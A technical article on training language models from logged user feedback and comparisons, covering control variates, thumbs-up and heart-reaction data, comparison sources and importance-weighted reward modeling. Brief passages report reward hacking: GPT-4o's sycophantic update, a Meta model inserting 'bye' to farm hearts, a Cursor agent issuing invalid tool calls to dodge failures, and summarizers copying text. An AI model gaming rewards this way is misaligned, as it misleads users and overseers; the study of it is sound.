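A control variate is a quantity that varies with a noisy estimate and can be used to cancel some of its noise. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler use two, and both also discourage the new system from copying the log.

The multiplicative one divides by the total probability that the new system gives to the logged translations:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{R}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t \delta_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t\mid x_t)}.$$

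Raising the probability of a poor translation now takes weight away from the good ones and lowers the estimate. But Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler show that a model can still maximize the estimate without translating well, by giving some probability to one translation with the highest reward in the log and none to any logged translation with a lower reward. The estimate also does not depend on where the freed probability goes, so it may go to translations worse than the logged ones.

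The additive control variate uses a reward predictor $\hat\delta(x,y)$, trained on the log, that can score translations no user has seen. Let $\bar\pi_t$ be the new system's probability for the logged translation divided by the average of these probabilities over the log. The combined estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DC}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Big[\big(\delta_t - c\,\hat\delta(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\bar\pi_t \;+\; c\sum_y \hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi(y\mid x_t)\Big].$$

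The sum over $y$ is the new system's average predicted reward, and the term before it uses the logged rewards to correct the predictor's errors. The simplest choice is $c=1$, but the variance is lowest when $c$ is the covariance of the actual and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predictions.

Suppose a log has two sentences. For the first, the old system displayed translation A and received a reward of 0.9. The only alternative, B, would have earned 0.3. For the second, the system displayed C and received 0.2. The alternatives, D and E, would have earned 0.7 and 0. The predictor's scores for A to E are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.

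| New system | True average reward | Plain estimate | Reweighted | With predictor, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, always C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always A, always D | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Always A, always E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A 1% of the time (otherwise B), always E | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The plain estimate is highest for the system that copies the log. Reweighting cannot distinguish the best of the four systems from the worst. Only the last column ranks them correctly, because the predictor happens to be right about D and E. If the predictor overrated E, training would move the system toward E, and nothing in the log would correct the error.

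With $c=1$, the predictor's part of the formula is the average proxy reward of the new policy's own outputs, which is the first term of the RLHF objective. RLHF leaves out the correction term, which is the part that depends on the logged actions.

### Results in simulation and on eBay

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these estimates without real users. They trained translation systems on text such as parliamentary proceedings, used them to translate sentences from another domain, and logged the most probable translation of each. The reward was the translation's BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human reference translation. They then trained the new system on the logged translations and their scores, without the references. One task used about 122,000 German sentences from TED talks, and the other 30,000 French sentences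 from news articles. The table gives BLEU on held-out test sentences.

| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighting only | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With predictor, c = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With predictor, c chosen for low variance | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| System tuned on the human references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, training on feedback for single translations achieved about 70% of the gain from training on the full references. The reward predictor helped even though its scores for individual TED sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average, perhaps because its errors nearly cancelled over the whole log.

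Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment with translations sampled at random, as the theory requires. The best method then gained 2.09 points on TED talks, hardly more than the 2.02 from deterministic logging. They suggest that varied source sentences provide implicit exploration. The same phrase may get different translations in different sentences, and their model scores features that many sentences share, so feedback on one sentence carries over to others. They did not test this conjecture separately. It does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns learning without such structure.

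Real ratings were much less useful. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish and users had rated from one to five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings. Users may have been judging the product, the photograph or the purchase rather than the translation.

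The starting system, which had not been trained on product titles, scored 28.38 BLEU. Training it on the star ratings with a reweighted estimate gave 28.19, the same as training on randomized ratings. Adding a reward predictor raised the predicted user rating but left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41, because the predictor greatly overrated translations with major faults. Training the system to reproduce all the logged translations, ignoring the ratings, raised BLEU to 34.47, so the log was useful as a source of product-title translations, but the ratings added nothing measurable.

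Kreutzer and colleagues got better results when they used clicks as feedback. They rewarded the words in a translated title that matched a shopper's Spanish search if the shopper clicked on the title. The resulting system reproduced 68% of the query words on test data, compared with 63% for a system that imitated the same logged translations without this reward, but BLEU rose by only 0.13. eBay's old system was a logging policy in both cases, so the usefulness of the log depended on whether the feedback measured translation quality.

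### Thumbs-up data from deployed chat models

Unlike the translation service, a deployed chat model usually samples its tokens at random, so its log contains some exploration. The company running it can also record each token's probability, and users give their thumbs-up to responses that the model wrote.

However, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, and dissatisfied users give more of it. If 10% of responses are bad, and users rate 4% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, then 31% of the ratings are negative. Propensities do not correct this bias, because they are the probabilities with which the model chose its responses. A second correction would need the probability that a user rates a response after seeing it. The paper's method instead groups conversations by topic and weights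 each group by its share of all traffic. This works only if, within each topic, users are as likely to rate a good response as a bad one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after completing the release. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

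The version of GPT-4o that users rated was a logging policy for those ratings. But OpenAI also says that during reinforcement learning the model writes new responses, which are then scored using reward signals. No user had seen these responses, so the thumbs signal presumably came from a model trained on earlier ratings, though OpenAI does not say so. This kind of training does not use the propensities of the responses that users rated.

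In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged messages from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would leave a heart reaction, which people do on about 0.1% of messages. They combined this reward model with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The KL penalty kept the policy close to that Llama model's starting version, but the method does not require the starting version to be the model whose messages users had rated.

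Across ten versions that Meta had not optimized for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. When Han and colleagues optimized against the reward model, heart reactions rose by 28% at the highest weight they tried. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended for no reason. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one.

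A rating may also reflect parts of the conversation other than the response it is attached to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions. Such models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. The team judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training.

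The reinforcement learning objective in their production system distinguishes the model being trained, its recent copy, the model that generated the batch and a reference model that averages earlier checkpoints. The deployed versions that users rated are not a separate policy in the formula, but they affected the data through the prompts, which are conversations that include earlier model responses. Training on prompts from the latest version's traffic increased the depth of user engagement by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions. The theory for recommender logs, by contrast, assumes that the policy does not affect which contexts arrive.

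Researchers outside these companies often have logs without propensities. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained open models on users' conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used the user's next message as feedback, rather than ratings, and raised or lowered each token's probability according to how the model's own prediction changed when it was given that message. An unbiased correction would need the GPT models' token probabilities, which the public data do not include, so they used a biased objective. An 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares its responses with another model's. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that user feedback in similar logs helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

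### Training directly on users' reactions

The coding tool Cursor most closely resembles the recommender. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they train it on whether people accept them. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. There is no separate reward model. The update formula requires suggestions sampled from the current model, so Cursor deploys each new version and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This keeps the importance weights near 1, whereas an old log would require very large ones. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher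 rate.

Even fresh data can be incomplete. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the method to Cursor's coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At first they discarded records in which the agent had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those records never produced a negative reward. Importance weighting could not have corrected this, since it only adjusts the weight of records that are still in the data. They fixed the problem by keeping the records and counting them as failures.

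A model that generates text can therefore be a logging policy. eBay's translation system was one, and so is each deployed version of Cursor's Tab model, because the feedback used for training was on their own outputs. An SFT model would also be one if a company deployed it, logged users' reactions to its responses and used those reactions to train a new model. Serving as the reference model in a KL penalty does not make it a logging policy, because a trainer can compute the penalty from a model whose responses nobody has rated.

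## OpenAI's summarization models and the sources of their comparisons

Reward models need rated responses, and in the textbook pipeline the SFT model generates all of them. Two early OpenAI projects recorded the source of each response their raters compared, and in the second project very few came from the reference model.

### Fixed and refreshed comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Raters picked the best of four outputs for each input.

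The team collected these choices in two ways. In one, the fixed version, the original model wrote every output that the raters saw, and the reward model did not change during reinforcement learning. The original model was also the reference model in the KL penalty. This setup is about as close as RLHF comes to having a logging policy, but the reward model's training did not use the original model's probabilities for those outputs.

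In the refreshed version, the team kept sampling outputs from the model as it trained, sent them to raters, and retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. They were concerned that a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs would have to score text from a policy that had moved away from the original model. The table shows how often a majority of three raters preferred each version's output.

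| Task | Labels | Refreshed data preferred | Fixed data preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

For the Reddit summaries, the paper's introduction gives 71%, but its results give 64%. The size of the advantage is uncertain anyway, because results varied a lot between training runs and repeating them with human raters was expensive. On the Reddit task, a model trained with 30,000 labels was preferred to one trained with 60,000 labels 60% of the time. Still, refreshed data gave better results on both summarization tasks and made almost no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have been easier because they needed so little data.

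Refreshing the data also made the raters harder to supervise. By the time the team identified a careless rater, the reward model had often already been trained on some of that person's labels. The summarization models trained on refreshed data learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Raters preferred these models' Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because checking for copying is a quick way to check accuracy. New comparisons can keep a reward model up to date with raters' choices but cannot correct those choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches, with the reward model frozen between them.

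### Who wrote the summaries

For their 2020 work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and retrained their models between batches. They call this method "offline", although the word usually suggests a single fixed dataset. They had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. An appendix gives the number of comparisons for every pair of sources, and the counts for the final reward models add up to about 64,700. Each comparison contains two summaries, and each source's share of the summaries is as follows.

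| Source of the summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Earlier supervised models | 46.3% |
| Reddit users who wrote the posts | 21.8% |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning | 18.0% |
| Best-of-n selection | 10.4% |
| Final supervised models | 3.5% |

Best-of-n means drawing n summaries from a supervised model and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The last row contains the reference models for the final training runs. The 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote 3.0% of the summaries, and it wrote both summaries in 1.6% of the comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote 0.5% of the summaries and did not write both in any comparison.

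### Optimizing too far, then collecting more data

The team also tested how strongly they could optimize against an earlier reward model, trained on about 47,100 comparisons. The supervised model used as the reference in these runs had written none of the summaries in those comparisons, and models trained with reinforcement learning had written only about 3%. The team trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

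The final reward models were trained on about 17,600 additional comparisons. In nearly half of these, raters compared two summaries from the same policy, which the team had optimized against the earlier reward model.

The effect of this on the distance between policy and data can be calculated. Let $\mu$ be the mixture of all the sources, where source $k$ has distribution $\mu_k$ and wrote a share $\alpha_k$ of the summaries:

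$$\mu(y\mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mu_k(y\mid x).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so $\mu(y\mid x)$ is at least $\alpha_k\,\mu_k(y\mid x)$. The ratio $\mu_k/\mu$ can therefore never exceed $1/\alpha_k$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k\,\|\,\mu) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}.$$

One of the policies in the new data was 19.0 nats from its reference model and wrote 6.7% of all the summaries. If the team assigned sources to posts at random, that policy was at most $\ln(1/0.067) = 2.7$ nats from the reward model's training distribution. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18.0 nats from its reference model. Its distance from the training data is unknown, but it could be much smaller than 18.0 nats, because the data included policies that had moved about that far.

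Stiennon and colleagues use a KL penalty for the usual two reasons, to keep the output varied and to keep it close to the reward model's training data. The penalty serves the second purpose only roughly, because it measures distance from the supervised fine-tuned model, which wrote 3% of that data. It would be the same if that model had written all of the data or none of it.

### Why the comparisons have no usable propensity

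Every record in ZOZOTOWN's log has one propensity. For a summary in OpenAI's data, the closest equivalent is its probability under the mixture $\mu$. To compute that, an engineer would have to run the summary through every contributing model. The best-of-n sources need an extra calculation, since a summary chosen from 128 draws can be up to 128 times as likely as it is under the model that generated it. For summaries written by Reddit users, the probabilities are unknown. An engineer could fit a language model to those summaries and use its probabilities, but these would be estimates, and London and Sandler's guarantee requires the true values.

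Even exact propensities would not turn comparisons into rewards. Suppose the first response in a pair comes from source $a$ and the second from source $b$, and let $c$ be 1 if the rater chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. If source $a$ has full support, importance weighting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\mu_a(y_1\mid x)}\,c\right] = \Pr\big(\text{a response from } \pi \text{ beats a response from } \mu_b\big).$$

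The result is a win rate against source $b$. Suppose three possible responses have true Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a policy always gives the second one. It wins 73% of the time against a source that always gives the first response, and 27% of the time against a source that always gives the third. Because the same policy can have such different win rates, a number computed from pairs with different comparison sources is a poor measure of its quality. A recommender's log does not have this problem, because a click is not a comparison against another source's output.

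To score a single response, a trainer must fit a model such as Bradley–Terry to the comparisons. If that model described raters perfectly, unlimited data from any sufficiently varied set of sources would give the same scores. If it doesn't, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that wrote the responses.

For example, raters who weigh several qualities might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the data compares only A with B, the reward model puts A one point above B. If the data compares A and B only with C, the reward model puts B one point above C and A one point below it. It then predicts that raters will choose B over A 88% of the time, although they choose A over B 73% of the time. Such indirect comparisons are common. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, 44% of the comparisons have a human-written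 summary on one side.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one a rater will choose. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions would not depend on the sources. With limited data, it would be less accurate for kinds of responses that the sources rarely produced.

### Reward models and the policies they score

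Developers often use comparisons between responses from an older checkpoint or from another family of models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This can work badly. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a model trained to predict preferences between responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and others. On pairs of responses from the model the developers wanted to train, its predictions matched human judgments 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

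Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that its own reward models were the most accurate on test comparisons collected with its chat model. This result fits the same pattern, but the test data also came from Meta's annotation program, so the advantage may partly reflect how its annotators judged responses.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *RewardBench 2*, using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from this model. The reward models' scores on a general benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

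Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Most reward models with at least a decent benchmark score raised that average to around 60, and their exact benchmark scores made little difference. But the results were much worse if the reward model had started from Meta's Llama Instruct, which comes from the same base model as the policy but was fine-tuned differently. They were also worse if the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap caused by the different starting model.

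This experiment is only indirect evidence about source policies, because it varied the reward model's starting network and prompts and did not isolate the effect of which policy generated the compared responses. It does show that a reward model can work well for choosing among the SFT model's responses but badly for training that model. Part of the reason may be that PPO can move the output much further from the SFT model than picking the best of 16 responses does, which moves it at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 = 1.8$ nats.

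General benchmarks also don't account for the effect of prompts. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on training prompts predicted how well it would train a language model much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with the results.

### Moving the data toward the policy

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues did this for Meta's AI characters. For each conversation, annotators compared either responses from a pool of models or responses that a model had rewritten using experts' prompts. After each batch, the team retrained its reward model on all the data. The table shows how often each version of the reward model predicted the annotators' choice.

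| Data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy was between 55% and 62% on a batch it had not yet been trained on, and above 72% once training included that batch, with little or no loss on older batches. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves, accuracy on future batches was lower, at 50% to 55%. The users' conversations changed between batches along with the models, so the drop cannot be attributed to the source policies alone.

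The team still had to limit optimization after collecting new data. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new model's responses to the old model's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time, and users' engagement depth fell 2.9% in the live test. The team took this as a sign that it had optimized beyond the range where the reward model was reliable, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. This target also limits how far a policy can move before the next batch of data, but it is based on predicted improvement instead of KL divergence.

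The advice for a fixed log is to keep the new policy near the old one, but collecting new comparisons reverses it. A company training a chat model can generate a response from the latest policy and pay someone to compare it with another, without deploying the model. The policy can then move further from the old one, because the new comparisons include the kinds of responses it now generates.

Summaries from the latest policy are harder to compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a Reddit user's. A policy's outputs tend to become more alike as training proceeds, so each label may provide less information when the team needs to correct smaller errors.

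Human labels are also expensive, and reweighting old comparisons toward the current policy avoids buying new ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses new responses but no new human labels. Its method estimates the reward model's average score for the policy's responses to each prompt, labels responses well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains the reward model on those labels. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a language model trained with the updated reward model improved from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2. But because the labels come from the reward model's own scores, a reward model that scores flawed responses too highly can have that mistake reinforced, whereas a human rater might catch it.

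### When a model's own responses are worse training data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *PILAF* (2025) says that DPO on old pairs becomes less effective as the model changes, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends generating new pairs from the current model at every step. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that generating new pairs from the current model helped some models and hurt others.

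They trained each model either on its own responses or on responses that other models had written to the same prompts for a public dataset called UltraFeedback. A preference model called PairRM labelled both sets in place of human raters. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Model | Before training | Trained on other models' responses | Trained on its own responses |
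|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on other models' responses | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on those of other models. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from other models', but after a round of training on other models' responses, it gained more from its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses, though its win rates are so low that this difference may be noise.

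Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples, because it rarely produces a response good enough to win a comparison. Once it can produce good responses, the quality of the examples matters more. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback responses. In the second round, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the UltraFeedback responses.

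They also propose a simple way to choose the data before training. PairRM compares the model's own responses with the alternatives, and the trainer uses whichever set wins more often. Zephyr's own responses won 40% of these comparisons at the start and 66% after a round of training on other models' responses, and the rule picked the better set both times. The rule failed when Zephyr had first trained on its own responses. Its own responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on the other models' responses still improved it more.

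The weak model's problem resembles the lack of support in a recommender's log, and stronger models can supply the missing responses. A reward model for reinforcement learning must also score whatever the policy writes during training, so its data also needs responses like the policy's own. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons included both kinds. Reddit users and supervised models wrote some of the summaries, and the optimized policies wrote others.

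## Reweighting a reward model toward the current policy

OpenAI's summaries came from too many sources for anyone to compute their propensities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the textbook pipeline, in which every response comes from the SFT model and so has a known propensity. It uses these propensities to correct the reward model's training without new labels, whereas a recommender's engineer uses them to estimate a new policy's reward.

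### An error that more data cannot fix

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Its best-fitting scores then depend on which policy wrote the compared responses, as in the earlier example of circular preferences.

Suppose summaries have length 1, 2 or 3, and raters like length 2 best. The reward model can only score a summary as a constant times its length.

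| Summary | True score | Share under SFT model | Share under later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Medium (2) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long (3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With unlimited comparisons of SFT summaries, the best constant is 0.34, because short summaries often lose to medium ones and long summaries are rare. With this constant and $\beta = 0.21$, the later policy in the table maximizes the RLHF objective. For that policy's summaries, the best constant is −0.34, because most of the informative comparisons are between medium and long summaries. The original reward model still rewards length, although longer summaries from this policy are usually worse.

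Let $L_\pi(\phi)$ be the reward model's average loss on pairs written by policy $\pi$. More SFT data brings the trained parameters closer to $\phi^\circ$, which minimizes $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. But the best parameters for scoring the current policy's responses are $\phi^*$, which minimizes $L_\pi$. By definition $L_\pi(\phi^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\phi^*)$, and more SFT data does not change this gap. Statisticians call this problem covariate shift under misspecification.

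The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn the scores 0, 1 and 0 from either policy's summaries. Some misspecification is likely in practice, and in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments the reward models were smaller than the model whose preferences they had to learn.

Correcting the constant does not fully solve the problem either. Neither 0.34 nor −0.34 shows that medium summaries are best, so the corrected model gives a better direction from the current policy but not a stopping point. Ackermann and colleagues likewise note that their correction does not guarantee an optimal policy.

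### A weight for each pair

They multiply the loss on each comparison by

$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the rater's choice cancels because it depends on the two responses, not on which model wrote them. In the example, a pair of one short and one medium summary gets a weight of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, and a pair of one medium and one long summary gets $1 \times 5 = 5$. Weighting raises the share of medium–long pairs from 8% in the SFT data to 40%, the same as in data from the later policy. This changes the reward model's best constant to −0.34 and requires no new comparisons.

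The denominator is necessary. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, weights each pair by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting corrects for the shift only if the SFT model gives every response the same probability.

They also prove a guarantee for the weighted reward model. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison has a loss above $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the parameters $\tilde\phi$ fitted to $n$ weighted comparisons satisfy

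$$L_\pi(\tilde\phi) - L_\pi(\phi^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n \;+\; W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this type of reward model can fit random labels on $n$ comparisons. Both terms shrink as the number of comparisons grows, so the weighted model approaches the best one for the current policy.

The factor $W$ determines how much data is needed. If scores lie between −1 and 1, then $C = 2.13$. With the 278,496 comparisons in Ackermann and colleagues' dataset and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is $0.011\,W$. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so it is at most 0.69 worse than the best model. The guarantee is therefore uninformative once $W$ exceeds about 63. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 1.5 times as likely, the pair's weight is $1.5^{100}$, or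 about $4\times10^{17}$.

This bound depends on the response whose probability increases by the largest factor, not on the KL divergence, which is an average log ratio. A policy can have a small KL divergence and still make a few responses far more likely.

### How many comparisons remain

The largest weight may be too pessimistic a measure, since it can belong to a pair that almost never occurs. Effective sample size describes the typical loss of information. A weighted average of $n$ independent quantities, each with variance $s^2$, has variance $s^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ such quantities has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

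$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]},$$

where the approximation uses the fact that importance weights average 1. In the three-length example $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 8.5, so 100,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 11,700 from the later policy would.

For text, the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log of the weight is a sum over the tokens of both responses. A sum of many small contributions is often close to normally distributed, which makes the weight itself log-normal. Let $\log w$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$ under the SFT model. Then

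$$\mathbb{E}[w] = e^{m+v/2} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; m = -\tfrac v2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{2m+2v} = e^{v}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-v}.$$

At $v = 10$ the divisor is about 22,000, so 100,000 comparisons provide about as much information as five. A modest change in the model can produce this variance. With two 50-token responses and uncorrelated tokens, each token's log ratio needs a variance of only 0.1, so token probabilities typically change by a factor of about 1.4.

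Under the same assumption, the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is $v/2$, or $v/4$ for each response.

| KL per response (nats) | Variance of pair's log weight | Effective size of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 36,800 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,830 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0002 |

An effective size below one means that the dataset almost certainly contains none of the pairs that should dominate the weighted loss.

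The RLHF objective gives the log-normal assumption some support. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the objective's optimum as an exponential tilt of the reference model, so each response's weight is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If the proxy rewards of SFT responses to a prompt are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, the weights are exactly log-normal and $v = 2s^2/\beta^2$. With $s = 1$, keeping $v$ at 10 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.45. Most of Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which would make $v$ 800 if training reached the optimum.

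A weaker conclusion holds for any distribution of weights. The average squared weight under the SFT model equals the average weight under the new policy. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence for a pair of responses. The plots in Ackermann et al. extend to 80 nats per response, or 160 per pair. At that distance, it would take more than $10^{69}$ weighted comparisons to provide as much information as one unweighted comparison.

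### Weights close to one

London and Sandler limited their weights with a floor on the propensities, which fails for whole responses. Ackermann and colleagues instead replace each weight with

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.001,\quad \alpha = 0.9.$$

The exponent alone turns a weight of $e^{20}$, or 485 million, into $e^{0.02}$, about 1.02. The denominator also caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so the weight cannot exceed 1.0023. A weight of $e^{-20}$ becomes about 0.98. So a comparison that the current policy is 485 million times more likely to produce than the SFT model counts only about 2% more than one it is 485 million times less likely to produce.

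The exponent removes the variance problem, but it also removes most of the correction. At $v = 10$, it raises the effective size of 100,000 comparisons from five to 99,999. Larger shifts leave somewhat more variation in the weights, since a weight of $e^{-160}$ becomes 0.85, but the weighted loss is still close to the ordinary one. The proof that the method converges to the best reward model for the current policy applies to the raw weights, not to weights raised to this exponent.

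Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios when responses have 106 tokens. The exponent for that mean would be 1/106, or about 0.009, for one response and about 0.005 for both responses together. Their exponent is thus five to nine times smaller than the geometric mean requires.

They did use raw weights in a small demonstration, where an action is a point in a plane and the reward model has four hidden units. Ordinary training stagnated, but retraining the reward model with importance weights led to a nearly optimal policy in three stages. This shows that importance weighting can correct a misspecified reward model when actions have two dimensions, but not that nearly equal weights can do so for text.

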